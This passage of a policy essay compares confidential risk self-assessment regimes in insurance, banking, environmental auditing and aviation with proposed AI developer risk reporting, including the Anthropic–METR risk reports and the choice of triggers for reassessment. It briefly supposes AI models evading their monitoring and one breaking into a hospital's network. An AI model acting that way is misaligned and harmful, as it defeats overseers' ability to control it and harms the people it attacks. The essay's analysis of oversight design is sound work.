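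Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, point out that Stafford's measure counts a missing form the same as a serious leak, so they looked instead at total toxic emissions by state and industry from 1989 to 2003. Privilege and limited immunity were associated with less pollution, while sweeping immunity was associated with more. Khanna and Diah (2011), in *Fostering Regulatory Compliance*, examined facilities owned by S&P 500 companies and found that privilege laws had no significant effect on whether firms audited themselves and were associated with worse compliance with the Clean Air Act.

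The studies therefore leave open whether privilege reduces pollution. They give little support to the claim that it makes firms look harder for problems, since neither the survey nor Khanna and Diah found such an effect. Guerrero and Innes mention later work by Stafford in which policies to encourage self-policing generally made disclosure more likely, but many of those policies offer lower penalties as well as secrecy. Stafford also describes a later study by Pfaff and Sanchirico of violations that companies disclosed to the EPA between 1994 and 1999. The typical violation was minor, such as failing to submit a report, so firms apparently disclosed minor violations more readily than serious ones.

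These results apply only partly to an ORSA. An environmental audit checks whether a company has already broken the law, so an honest audit can mean admitting an offence. An ORSA mostly assesses what could go wrong in future, and an insurer does not incriminate itself by reporting that a hurricane would cost it $500m. Because the insurer has less to fear from being honest, confidentiality probably has less effect. Many of the environmental laws also kept audits from the regulator, which Section 8 does not do.

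A direct test would compare ORSA reports written with and without legal protection, but nobody seems to have done one. Section 8 makes such a test harder because it keeps independent researchers from reading the reports.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

People who favour confidential reporting often cite aviation. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report safety problems, including their own errors, to NASA, which removes the names before it shares the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend a pilot's licence, agrees not to use the reports for enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually also avoid a penalty for it.

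Large numbers of people use the system, which suggests that protection can encourage frankness. But it differs from Section 8 in several ways. The reports come from individuals, who want to keep their licences but gain little from making an airline look safe. The reports also go to an agency with no power to punish anyone. And because pilots get both anonymity and relief from penalties, we can't tell from the system how much secrecy alone achieves.

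The closest parallel for AI is a reporting channel for engineers rather than companies. An engineer who notices that a model has evaded its monitoring could report it to a neutral body without first clearing the wording with the company's lawyers. The company's own risk assessment would still go through those lawyers.

### An AI risk report in two versions

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that covered how much AI was speeding up its own research. The company also gave a private version to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. The two versions allow a rare comparison between what a company publishes and what it writes in confidence.

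In the public version, Anthropic reported a considerable speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

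The public sentence was consistent with that estimate, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

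The company wrote more openly in private, as supporters of confidentiality would predict. But this is only one case, and the protection came from an arrangement with METR, not from a law about lawsuits. The episode also supports the critics, because the public learned about the difference only because METR was able to describe it.

On the same day, METR published a second, broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The insurance model act also justifies confidentiality by the risk of harm from competitors, and a bar on private lawsuits would do little to reduce that risk.

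METR had negotiated the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Under Section 8, an insurance commissioner would need the insurer's written consent to publish something similar about an ORSA. Readers of METR's assessment at least know that its conclusions rest on evidence they cannot see. This matters because METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

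Redactions also don't account for everything a company holds back, because a developer can keep evidence private by leaving it out of its report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), about an earlier Anthropic report, found no specific redactions to comment on. But Anthropic's report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the company had summarised without publishing.

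Risk reports don't always need heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A company's research speed is probably more commercially sensitive than its agents' misbehaviour, so the right amount of secrecy may depend on the risk being assessed.

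### What plaintiffs could obtain from an AI developer

California's SB 53 protects developers' filings less than Section 8 protects an ORSA. Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use are exempt from public-records requests, but the law does not add Section 8's bars on subpoenas, discovery and testimony. A developer that redacts a document before publishing it must keep the full version for five years, so a plaintiff will know that there is an unredacted version to request.

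Lawsuits over AI harm are already common enough for the confidentiality of self-assessments to matter. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. OpenAI disputes this description of ChatGPT and points to its protections for young users. A court in such a case would want to know what the company's staff had concluded about the danger, and when.

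If Congress copied Section 8 into an AI law, the clause would have a limited effect on these cases. The states could still ask OpenAI for its own copy of any assessment, and Section 8's bars on discovery, evidence and testimony apply to private lawsuits, not government ones like these. The clause would matter more in the more than a dozen private suits against OpenAI, but those plaintiffs could also request the assessments from the company directly.

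An NCOIL-style privilege would matter much more if lawmakers extended it to AI safety assessments. It would cover the company's own copy, stop lawyers from questioning employees about the assessment, and apply in government cases as well as private ones. Parents suing over a child's death might then be unable to use the assessment in which the developer predicted the danger. This would clearly disadvantage people who have been harmed, and the evidence from environmental audits gives little reason to expect much extra candour in return. Like the factory with the $6m repair, developers would also lose one reason to act on what they find.

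The NAIC's laws suggest a narrower approach. They let a commissioner disclose facts about a data breach without the insurer's consent, because the breach affects customers directly. The commissioner does need consent to disclose the contents of an ORSA, which may reveal business plans. An AI law could make the same distinction. Officials could publish that a model broke into a hospital's network and which safeguards failed, while keeping the developer's forecasts for its next model confidential.

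### The cost of discarding the data

Section 8's ban on permanent databases applies to the NAIC and consultants, but a commissioner can keep every report that insurers file. A small state may receive only a handful each year, while the NAIC could in principle learn from about 300. Suppose an insurer assumes that hurricanes and financial markets are unrelated. A supervisor can tell whether that assumption is unusual from 300 reports but not from five.

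The ban also makes forecasts harder to check. A consultant who finishes analysing a Wisconsin insurer's report in June 2027 must return or destroy the information by June 2029. If the report contained a five-year projection, the consultant will no longer have it when the fifth year arrives. The commissioner could send it again, but someone would have to remember to request it. Researchers found the bias in German banks' estimates only because they could compare different banks' predictions about the same borrower.

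For AI, the effect of a rule copied from Section 8 would depend on who does the analysis. The rule would hardly matter if one government office received and studied every developer's reports. Under the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills, however, independent verification organisations would test the models. A verifier that had to discard its data after each test could not tell whether this year's model was more deceptive than last year's, or whether one developer's safeguards failed more often than another's.

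Serious incidents are also rare at any one company. Suppose each of five developers independently has a certain kind of incident once every five years on average. Over three years, an analyst who sees one developer's records has about a 45% chance of seeing at least one such incident. An analyst who sees all five sets of records has about a 95% chance, and can begin to look for a common cause.

Thieves who broke into a central archive could steal every developer's secrets at once. Descriptions of how to defeat a model's safeguards would be valuable to criminals and hostile states. Developers might also write less if they expected a leak. A law could reduce these dangers by letting verifiers keep test scores, forecasts and dates while requiring them to delete step-by-step methods.

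Removing companies' names would protect frontier developers less than it protects banks. The ECB supervises more than a hundred banks, so readers can learn little about any one of them from an average. With only about five frontier developers, a well-informed reader could often guess which one had an incident, and each developer could subtract its own figures from the total to learn about its rivals.

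## Should assessments follow the calendar or events?

Even a candid report can mislead a supervisor if the firm has changed since writing it. Most regimes therefore set a regular date for the assessment and list events that require a new one sooner. They differ in how much they rely on each, and in whether the supervisor is told about the extra assessments.

### What a fixed date does well

Most insurers set their budget, reinsurance and dividend once a year. If they assess their risks at the same time, the plan and the assessment use the same forecasts, and insurers can still change the plan if the result is bad. UnitedHealth Group, a large US health insurer, made this argument to the NAIC in July 2026. Knowing the date in advance also helps directors, who have limited time, set some aside for the assessment.

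A fixed date makes one year's figures comparable with the next year's. It also stops a firm from waiting until its figures look good, such as at the end of a quarter in which share prices rose.

Scheduled assessments also catch slow changes. An insurer whose coastal business grows by 4% a quarter may never see a change it considers significant, but after five years its exposure will have more than doubled.

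The case for event triggers is that some risks change in a day. An insurer can buy a competitor, lose a reinsurance contract or launch a product the day after it files its report, and the supervisor may rely on that report for another year. If the trigger applies before a deal closes, the assessment can still influence the decision. But event triggers only work if someone at the firm notices the event and admits that it matters.

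### The American gap

The US model act ties the ORSA to both the calendar and events, but ties the report only to the calendar. An insurer must conduct a new ORSA after a significant change in risk, a term the act does not define, but does not have to produce a new report.

Suppose the insurer with the hurricane exposure is American and files its report on 1 June. On 1 July it doubles the exposure, so it must carry out a new ORSA. The commissioner has already received this year's report and cannot demand another. "Year" here seems to mean a calendar year, since the NAIC's drafting note discusses when in the calendar year an insurer should file. If so, the commissioner could request another report in January, six months after the change. If the insurer keeps to its usual date, the next report arrives eleven months after the change, when the hurricane season has ended.

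The commissioner can still ask for supporting documents, which should include the insurer's record of the July assessment. But the act does not require the insurer to disclose that it carried one out, so the commissioner would need some other reason to ask. A one-page notice would solve most of this problem with little extra work. Swiss and Australian insurers already have to tell their supervisors promptly when their capital position worsens sharply.

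### July or December?

American supervisors and insurers have argued more about the annual filing date than about this gap. The model act sets no date, so that each insurer can file when it finishes its planning, but some states have set their own.

In the NAIC's survey of late 2025, one respondent proposed a 1 July deadline for everyone. A July report would arrive in time for the holding company analysis, in which supervisors review each insurance group as a whole in October. Another respondent also supported a single national date but wanted 1 December, arguing that a July deadline would come before the board had reviewed the stress tests and the results. Its second choice was to let each group's lead state set the date.

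The choice matters more than five months might suggest, because a December report misses that year's October review. If both reports use figures from the end of 2025, the delay looks like this:

| | Filed 1 July 2026 | Filed 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the figures on filing | 6 months | 11 months |
| First October review that can use them | 2026 | 2027 |
| Age of the figures by then | 9 months | 21 months |

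An insurer that files in December could use mid-year figures, which would be 15 months old by the October 2027 review. Supervisors can also read a report when it arrives, without waiting for October. Still, the NAIC's staff suggested considering a national date before the October review.

On 28 May the subgroup in charge of the manual put off a decision on a national filing date, leaving it to a drafting group, and asked the states which of them had filing dates. Insurers can still file according to their own planning cycle, but the subgroup added an exception to the 2026 manual for those whose home state has adopted a specific filing date. It also added a note that supervision works better when the report arrives early enough for the group review.

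NAMIC, an insurers' trade group, objected even to this clause and asked the NAIC to delete it. It warned that states could read the clause as a suggestion to set dates, which might force insurers to change when they assess their risks. Forvis Mazars' *July 2026 NAIC-Related Activity* (2026) lists the filing time frame among the points still in dispute when supervisors adopted the manual on 23 July. Work on the 2027 edition was due to begin in September.

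The largest euro-area banks send the ECB a board-signed capital statement and year-end figures within two and a half months of year-end, which casts doubt on the claim that boards need until December. The insurers' point about planning is stronger. If a company sets its plan in the autumn, an assessment finished in June describes the old plan. A July report followed by a short update on the new plan would make the assessment both early and current, although insurers would then have two filings to prepare.

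### How the ECB collects changes during the year

Since the 2025 review cycle, the ECB has split the filing it requires from banks into two parts. The March deadline covers only the documents that need a common date, such as the board's statement, the latest capital plan and the year-end figures. Banks submit policies, stress-test documents, descriptions of methods and reports on model testing as these come into force internally, or in monthly batches if they and their supervisors agree.

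When the bank revises a document, it describes the main changes. In March it adds a guide to the whole file that marks each document as new, unchanged, or with minor or major changes, and it confirms that the file is complete and up to date. A supervisor can go straight to the new material without comparing two long reports.

The bank doesn't need its board to approve a document again before sending it to the ECB. If the board approved a new method for measuring risk in August and staff began using it in September, the bank can send the existing description. This keeps the work of frequent filing low.

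A bank files when it changes a document, so the system can miss changes in risk that leave the documents the same. A bank could double its lending to hotels under an existing policy and have nothing new to file. The ECB partly addresses this by telling banks to update their capital plans swiftly after material unforeseen developments, such as a geopolitical shock or a change in interest rates. But those examples all come from outside the bank, and rapid growth is usually the bank's own choice.

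### Silicon Valley Bank grows faster than its supervision

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in California took deposits mainly from technology companies and their investors, and put much of the money into long-term securities. Its assets grew by 271% between the end of 2018 and the end of 2021, compared with 29% for the US banking industry, according to *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, part of the Federal Reserve's 2023 review of the bank's failure. At the end of 2022, the bank's parent company had about $212bn of assets, and 94% of its deposits were above the deposit insurance limit.

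US rules become stricter as a bank gets bigger. In 2018, after Congress relaxed the law, the Fed raised the threshold for its large-bank supervision from $50bn of assets to $100bn. The Federal Reserve found that this delayed stricter supervision of SVB by at least three years. Many of the rules also gave a bank time to prepare after it crossed the line. The Federal Reserve compared what SVB faced with what would have applied under the old rules:

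| | Old rules | Rules that applied to SVB |
|---|---|---|
| First capital plan | April 2019 | April 2022 |
| First stress test by the Fed | 2020 | 2024 |
| Stress tests by the bank itself | Twice a year | None required after 2018 |
| Tests of whether it could run short of cash | Monthly | Quarterly, from the third quarter of 2022 |

Some rules used a bank's average assets over four quarters, which added to the delay for growing banks. A bank that starts with $60bn of assets and adds $20bn every quarter reaches $100bn after two quarters. Its four-quarter average doesn't exceed $100bn until two quarters later, when the bank has $140bn.

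Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) moved into large-bank supervision in February 2021. The new team started from an assessment issued that May, which relied on examinations from the previous autumn. The bank had kept growing rapidly in between. Staff described the change as a "cliff effect". Supervisors had not prepared by examining the bank more intensively as it approached $100bn, partly because senior officials did not want them to apply large-bank standards early. The Fed had also paused some examinations during the pandemic.

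Interest rates rose in 2022 and SVB's securities lost value. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21bn of them at an after-tax loss of $1.8bn and planned to raise $2.25bn of capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40bn the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100bn more on 10 March. The actual and expected withdrawals together equalled about 85% of the bank's deposits, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*. California's regulator closed the bank on the morning of 10 March, a year before SVB was due to take its first Fed stress test.

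A growth trigger would have produced assessments sooner. Suppose a bank had to reassess itself whenever its assets had grown by 25% since its last assessment. SVB would have reached that mark five times over those three years, compared with once for a bank growing at the industry's pace. Unlike a fixed size threshold, this trigger requires the most assessments from the fastest-growing banks.

But better timing might not have saved SVB. The Fed's 2022 stress test would have helped only if its scenario had included a sharp rise in interest rates. The bank also had earlier warnings. It had breached its own limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017, and in April 2022 it dealt with a breach by changing its assumptions about how long deposits would stay. When it began the required tests for cash shortages that July, it failed them repeatedly, and managers switched to less conservative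 assumptions. The Fed inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) also blames managers for emphasising growth without adequate controls.

Supervisors knew about many of SVB's problems. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors spent more than seven months preparing an enforcement agreement, and the bank failed before they delivered it. Event triggers would have given them more information, but they were already slow to act on what they had.

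The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) warns that its staff wrote the review with hindsight and in about six weeks. The dates in the table are firm, but the claim that the older rules would have made SVB safer is a judgement. The Fed also acknowledges that SVB might have limited its growth to stay below the older thresholds.

### How far a yearly report trails AI models

AI developers replace their products much faster than insurers do. If a developer renews its risk report every T months, the report is on average T/2 months old. If the report was already L months out of date on publication, and the developer releases a model every r months, then on average the number of models released since the assessment is

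(T/2 + L) ÷ r

If a developer reports yearly, publishes without delay and releases a model every two months, the latest report leaves out an average of (12/2 + 0) ÷ 2 = 3 models, rising to six just before the next report. If the developer needs three months to write and approve the report, the average rises to 4.5.

Release dates from 2026 allow a rough check. Take a report completed on 30 June and read on 30 November. At one release every two months, it should be 2.5 models behind. The table counts only the main models:

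| Developer | Main models since 30 June | Number |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 (cleared for broad launch in July), GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 (September), Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 November) | 2 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon (safety report published in October) | 1 |

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 count once because they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. On this count, a two-month interval is about right for OpenAI and Anthropic but too short for Google. The count covers only five months, and including smaller models would raise the totals.

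Counting releases also gives every new model equal weight, though one may be a minor update and the next may be able to break into networks that its predecessor could not. If AI is making research at Anthropic nearly twice as fast, as the company privately estimated, a six-month-old report there may be as outdated as a year-old one used to be.

A developer that needs a month to write a report would have to renew it every two months to keep it no more than one model behind on average. The developer also releases a model every two months, so it would make more sense to tie the report to the release. California already does this for its model reports.

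California's size threshold can lag behind a company's growth because it is based on the previous year's revenue. A company whose revenue rises from $200m in 2027 to $2bn in 2028 would not count as large until 2029, by which time it could have released half a dozen models.

### Which event should trigger an AI assessment?

A release is easy to identify, but the developer's own staff may have used the model for months by then. The main alternatives occur at different points in a model's life:

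| Trigger | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Leaves the most time to prepare safeguards | Nobody can test the model yet |
| First internal use | Comes before the model can act on the company's own systems | Outsiders cannot see when it happens |
| Public release | Has a clear date | Comes after months of possible internal harm |
| Capability threshold | Follows the danger most closely | Depends on when and how the developer tests |
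| Incident | Relies on something that actually happened | Comes after the harm, or a near miss |

At the start of training, a developer can only forecast the model's capabilities. The forecast is useful if the developer later compares it with the finished model, as Australian insurers compare each year's results with their last plan. A developer whose models regularly turn out more capable than it predicted should allow a wider margin next time.

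In practice, capability thresholds depend on a timetable, although they look like the best trigger because they concern the risk itself. A developer learns that a model has crossed a threshold only when it runs the test, so a developer that tests every three months could find out almost three months late. One test before release is not enough, because a model can also become more dangerous without new training, for example when its developer connects it to better tools.

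If a law could have only one trigger, first internal use would probably be the best choice. By then the developer can test the model, but hasn't yet given it access to the company's code and computers or announced a launch date that would be embarrassing to miss. The law should define use to exclude researchers testing the model on an isolated machine, because the assessment depends on their work, but to include having the model write code for the company.

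### Too many triggers, and changes that firms call minor

Adding triggers quickly increases the workload. A developer that built six new models a year and assessed each at the start of training, at first internal use and at release would write 18 assessments, or about one every three weeks. Five such developers would produce 90 a year. If one official needed two weeks to review each assessment, the regulator would need about four full-time reviewers, which a national government could afford.

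The greater danger of frequent assessments is that nobody will think hard about any of them. Staff who write an assessment every three weeks will copy most of the last one, and directors will stop reading. The ECB's method would help. A developer could keep one full assessment on file, at each trigger send only what had changed, and mark each part as new, unchanged, or changed in minor or major ways.

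Developers would then have a reason to call an update minor, since doing so would avoid weeks of work and perhaps a delayed launch. In California, the developer initially decides whether a modification is substantial enough to need a new report, much as an American insurer judges changes in its own risks.

A firm can also divide a large change into small ones. Suppose a law requires a new assessment when a model's score on a test of hacking ability rises by 20%. A developer releases ten updates that each raise the score by 5%. No single update reaches the trigger, but the last version scores 63% higher than the first. Comparing each version with the last one the developer fully assessed would prevent this. The fourth update would then require a new assessment, because four 5% rises compound to almost 22%.

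A numerical rule still misses whatever the test doesn't measure, so the regulator would also need the power to order an assessment even when nothing has triggered one. Developers could also record why they classified each update as minor. If one of these updates turned out to let a model evade its monitoring, investigators could see whether the developer had tested for that or had assumed it would not happen.

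## How much should supervisors challenge the firm's own view?

A developer's record of its reasons helps only if someone with the skill and power to object reads it. If supervisors question nothing, the firm approves itself, as HBOS did when it concluded that it needed less capital than the standard formula required. Questioning everything is also risky, because the firm's staff learn which answers satisfy the supervisor and write those. The firm's assessment then repeats the supervisor's opinions, and nobody looks for dangers the supervisor has missed.

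### Six degrees of challenge

Take the insurer that has $1,000m of capital and puts its need at $707m because it assumes that hurricanes, markets and old claims are unrelated. Its supervisor could respond in six ways, from the mildest to the most forceful:

| Degree | What the supervisor does about the $707m |
|---|---|
| Reading | Notes that the insurer assumed no correlation |
| Asking | Asks why, and what the insurer would need if the assumption were wrong |
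| Examining on site | Checks the data and the model, and interviews the staff who chose the assumption |
| Comparing firms | Finds that similar insurers assume a correlation of 0.25, which would raise the need to about $857m |
| Imposing a consequence | Requires another $150m, or limits dividends until the insurer justifies its assumption |
| Replacing the test | Ignores the insurer's method, adds up the three losses and requires $1,200m |

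An insurer with good evidence can defend its correlation estimate when the supervisor questions or examines it. Comparison with other insurers puts more pressure on it to conform. Even if its risks are unrelated, copying the usual correlation of 0.25 may be easier than arguing for zero every year. Once the supervisor replaces the test, the insurer has no regulatory reason to estimate the correlation.

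US insurance supervisors mostly read firms' self-assessments, ask questions about them and conduct examinations. The ECB also compares banks with one another and can raise their capital requirements through its Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP), while the Federal Reserve uses its own stress test to set large banks' stress buffers.

### How American states review an ORSA report

Insurers that must file ORSA reports account for about 90% of US premium, according to papers of the NAIC's *Financial Analysis Solvency Tools (E) Working Group* (2026). States generally review these reports as part of their existing work. In Minnesota, for example, the law requires the commissioner to use procedures similar to those for analysing and examining other large insurers (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Contents of ORSA Summary Report*, 2024).

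A financial analyst at the state insurance department reads the report first. The analyst has 180 days to review a single insurer's report. For a group, the lead state has 120 days to review the report and share its analysis with the other states where the group has insurers.

The NAIC's *Risk-Focused Surveillance (E) Working Group and ORSA Implementation (E) Subgroup* (2020) proposed a template for this work. For each key risk, the analyst records the insurer's controls and limits, its normal exposure, the stress it chose and its exposure under that stress. The analyst also notes how much the insurer deducts for diversification, which should reveal the hurricane insurer's assumption. The template ends with feedback for the insurer and a list of points for examiners to test.

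The NAIC also tells analysts to limit their intervention. It expects a continuing dialogue with the insurer but no specific action, and it asks regulators to be cautious about changing their supervisory plans for an insurer because of its ORSA. Analysts should not make insurers organise their risks in a particular way, since that "would eliminate the 'Own' aspect of the ORSA and defeat its purpose". Instead, analysts sort the risks into the NAIC's nine standard categories themselves.

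An example in the NAIC's latest draft guidance shows how mild the result can be. A health insurer has so little capital that it is operating under a recovery plan. Its ORSA lists only operational risks and does not quantify them. The supervisor's analyst thinks the insurer's main danger is running short of cash, and will ask it to cover liquidity and financial risks in the next ORSA, which could be a year away. The supervisor also gets monthly capital figures from the insurer in the meantime, but the ORSA has added little in a case where the supervisor badly needed it. The NAIC took comments on the draft until 31 August, according to the minutes of its *Examination Oversight (E) Task Force* (2026).

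Examiners can test the work behind the report. Most states require an examination at least once every three to five years, according to the NAIC's *Financial Analysis Handbook* (2026). An insurer that adopts a flawed model just after an examination could therefore file about five reports based on it before the next examination. A department with concerns can examine the insurer sooner, hire an independent expert, demand a corrective plan, or restrict or revoke the insurer's licence. None of these measures translates a disagreement about one assumption into an amount of extra capital, as a bank's capital add-on can.

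The quality of the reviews has also varied. Before the 2020 revisions, state regulators examined one another's work and found that some reviews were very long but lacked clear conclusions or clear feedback for the insurer. Some analysts had not used the main risks from the ORSA in their other work on the company. In response, the NAIC introduced the new template and replaced the numerical rating of each insurer's risk management with a written assessment.

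Analysts could also put too much trust in the chief risk officer's signature. In its guidance, the NAIC tells them that the officer's attestation indicates that the information is accurate, but the officer attests to much less than that.

### Too much detail or too little?

In the NAIC survey that closed on 21 November 2025, some insurers complained that supervisors were taking over the exercise. One wrote that states had begun asking for detailed breakdowns that it did not use in managing risk. Another said expectations had become "increasingly prescriptive" even though the written guidance did not contain them.

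A health insurer had talked to others and heard of reports ranging from a handful of pages to over five hundred. Length did not always match a company's size or complexity. It often depended on what the company had filed before, because regulators rarely let insurers remove material once they had included it. Suppose an insurer's first report, in 2015, was 60 pages long, and each year the insurer added ten pages to answer the supervisor's questions and removed none. Its 2026 report would be 170 pages long, even if the business had not changed.

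Regulators had the opposite complaint. One state said some newer filers sent too little detail and it often had to ask for more. Another respondent, apparently a supervisor, suspected that some insurers did not want to put effort into assessing their exposures. Someone else wanted insurers to model every key risk and include a worst case in which several happened at once, a test that the hurricane insurer's assumption lets it avoid.

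NAIC staff responded to the complaints about capital breakdowns by recommending that the manual ask for capital by risk. This made an informal request official, but it also let every insurer see what supervisors wanted. The staff suggested only further discussion of the five-hundred-page reports.

People volunteered these comments, and those with a grievance are more likely to write in, so the comments don't establish how common either complaint is or whether requests have grown. Both sides could be right if new filers send too little and established ones can never cut anything. A state could check by counting pages and follow-up questions for each year since 2015, but outsiders cannot because the reports are confidential. The state could also let each extra request lapse after three years unless the analyst renews it.

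### What happens to banks when supervision changes

The survey cannot show whether firms become safer when supervisors challenge them. To study the effects of supervision, economists have looked for cases where similar banks were supervised differently for reasons unrelated to their own condition.

One began in 1983, when the regional supervisor of savings and loan associations (thrifts), which specialised in home loans, moved from Little Rock to Dallas. The office covered five states, from New Mexico to Mississippi. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move. Only two of those who stayed worked in the field, and they had to watch almost 500 thrifts. Later in that decade's thrift crisis, each supervisor normally had no more than three thrifts to watch.

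In *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2018) studied federally chartered thrifts, which faced nearly identical rules in every district. During roughly two years of weak supervision, thrifts in the affected district raised their risky property investments by about seven percentage points of assets. They also grew faster and used accounting tricks to inflate their capital ratios. More of them failed, and the failures cost taxpayers more, partly because supervisors were slower to close insolvent thrifts.

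Seven percentage points is a lot for a lender with little capital. A thrift with $100m of assets and $3m of capital would have put another $7m into risky property. A 40% loss on that $7m would be $2.8m, nearly all of the thrift's capital.

The regional economy does not easily explain these results, because similar commercial banks in the same area that had a different supervisor did not show the same pattern. The extra risk-taking also stopped after staff arrived from other parts of the country (Kandrac and Schlusche 2017, an earlier version of the study). The national board sent in 250 people for six weeks in 1986, according to their presentation of the study.

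The district lost far more of its supervisors than of its examiners. Examiners checked the accounts for breaches of the rules but had no authority to question the value of a loan. Supervisors judged the quality of the loans and managers, and could press the board to make changes. So the move mainly removed the people who challenged thrifts' judgement. But the number of examinations also fell and did not recover until 1986, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of losing supervisors from the effect of fewer examinations.

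A second natural experiment comes from a 1994 law under which state and federal examiners take turns at many state-chartered banks, every 12 or 18 months. Because the schedule is fixed, federal examiners do not arrive only when a bank is in trouble. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used it to compare how the two treated the same bank. Their sample covered banks with less than $10bn of assets from 1996 to 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*

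Federal examiners downgraded a bank's safety rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. The gap was widest in ratings of management quality, where examiners have the most room for judgement. Banks also reported more bad loans, lower profits and higher capital ratios under federal examiners. Many of those loans had probably been bad for some time, and a tougher examiner got the bank to report them. This matters for self-assessment because the same bank, under the same rules, reported its condition differently depending on who examined it.

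Agarwal and colleagues found it unlikely that friendly state examiners complement strict federal ones by learning things the federal examiners do not, as a defender of gentle supervision might argue. State examiners partly reversed the federal downgrades when their turn came, and they were especially lenient when the local economy was weak, which is when a bank most needs a thorough examination. A bank was more likely to get into severe trouble later if its two examiners' ratings were further apart.

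State regulators seem to have been lenient mainly because they worried about the local economy and lacked money and skilled staff. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the theory that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them.

Neither study shows whether more attention helps a bank that already receives plenty. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser tested this in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020). The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district receive the most supervisory attention, so a $20bn bank would receive more if it were the largest in its district than if it were the tenth largest. Compared with similar banks, those near the top of their district had less risky loans and suffered less in industry downturns, but did not grow more slowly or earn less. In an earlier version, which Kandrac and Schlusche describe, the closely supervised banks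 set aside similar amounts for loan losses even though fewer of their borrowers had fallen behind, which suggests that these banks estimated their losses more cautiously.

These studies make it hard to argue that firms make better judgements when supervisors leave them alone. But they measure the overall effect of supervision by people who could impose consequences, and none of them examined an ORSA or an ICAAP. They are weaker evidence that a state analyst's feedback letter helps, because the insurer can reply to it without changing anything.

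### When the supervisor's test takes over

A large US bank whose stress buffer depends on the Federal Reserve's models has less reason to improve its own models. It may gain more from a model that predicts the Fed's results. If every bank built one, they would all miss the risks that the Fed misses.

Outsiders cannot compare banks' internal models, so the evidence is indirect. *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala, 2015) found that the losses the Fed projected for each bank in 2013 were almost perfectly correlated with those it projected in 2014. A bank could therefore have guessed much of its next result from its last one. *Stress Testing Effects on Portfolio Similarities Among Large US Banks* (Falk Bräuning and José Fillat, 2019) found that the largest banks' loan portfolios had grown more alike since the tests began in 2011.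 Banks that did badly in the tests made their portfolios more like those of banks that did well.

Banks' lending has converged, but this does not prove that their models have. Some of the convergence may also be what the Fed wanted, if banks dropped loans that really were too risky.

Shared models can lead every firm to miss the same risk. Suppose five banks each have a 20% chance of overlooking a particular risk. If their models are independent, the chance that all five overlook it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If all five copy the supervisor's model, the chance is 20%. Real models share some data and methods, so the true figure would usually lie in between. A supervisor can keep some of the benefit of independent models by running its own test alongside the firm's and asking the firm to explain the difference.

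### Who could challenge an AI developer?

AI developers have already faced some challenge from outside. METR, for example, publicly concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

METR could not make Anthropic hand over more evidence, correct the report or add a safeguard. This mattered little here because METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but it could not have made Anthropic act even if it had concluded that the risk was high. A US insurance commissioner is in nearly the opposite position and can demand documents and take action, but cannot publish what an ORSA contains.

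A good challenger needs skilled staff, access to the models and evidence, and enough independence to give an unwelcome answer. The candidates each lack something:

| Challenger | Staff | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| State regulator | Would have to recruit specialists | Filings that the law requires | May worry about local jobs and tax revenue |
| Federal testing body (CAISI) | May be too few to keep up | Mostly voluntary at present | May face political pressure over national competitiveness |
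| Licensed private verifier | Can pay more | Would depend on the law | May want repeat business from the developer |
| Nonprofit such as METR | Already has specialists | Needs the developer's consent | May fear losing access |
| Government evaluators inside companies | Would have to recruit specialists | Closest to the work | May come to identify with colleagues |

Pay may be a serious obstacle for governments. The NAIC's guidelines suggest $77,000 to $123,000 for a senior financial analyst and up to $210,000 for a chief analyst, before local adjustments. AI companies can offer far more to someone who understands frontier models. A regulator with ten specialists could lose most of them to one developer's recruiting drive. The thrift supervisor's move to Dallas shows how quickly firms can take advantage of such a loss. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by paying specialists outside the normal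 civil service scale and keeping evaluators in reserve elsewhere.

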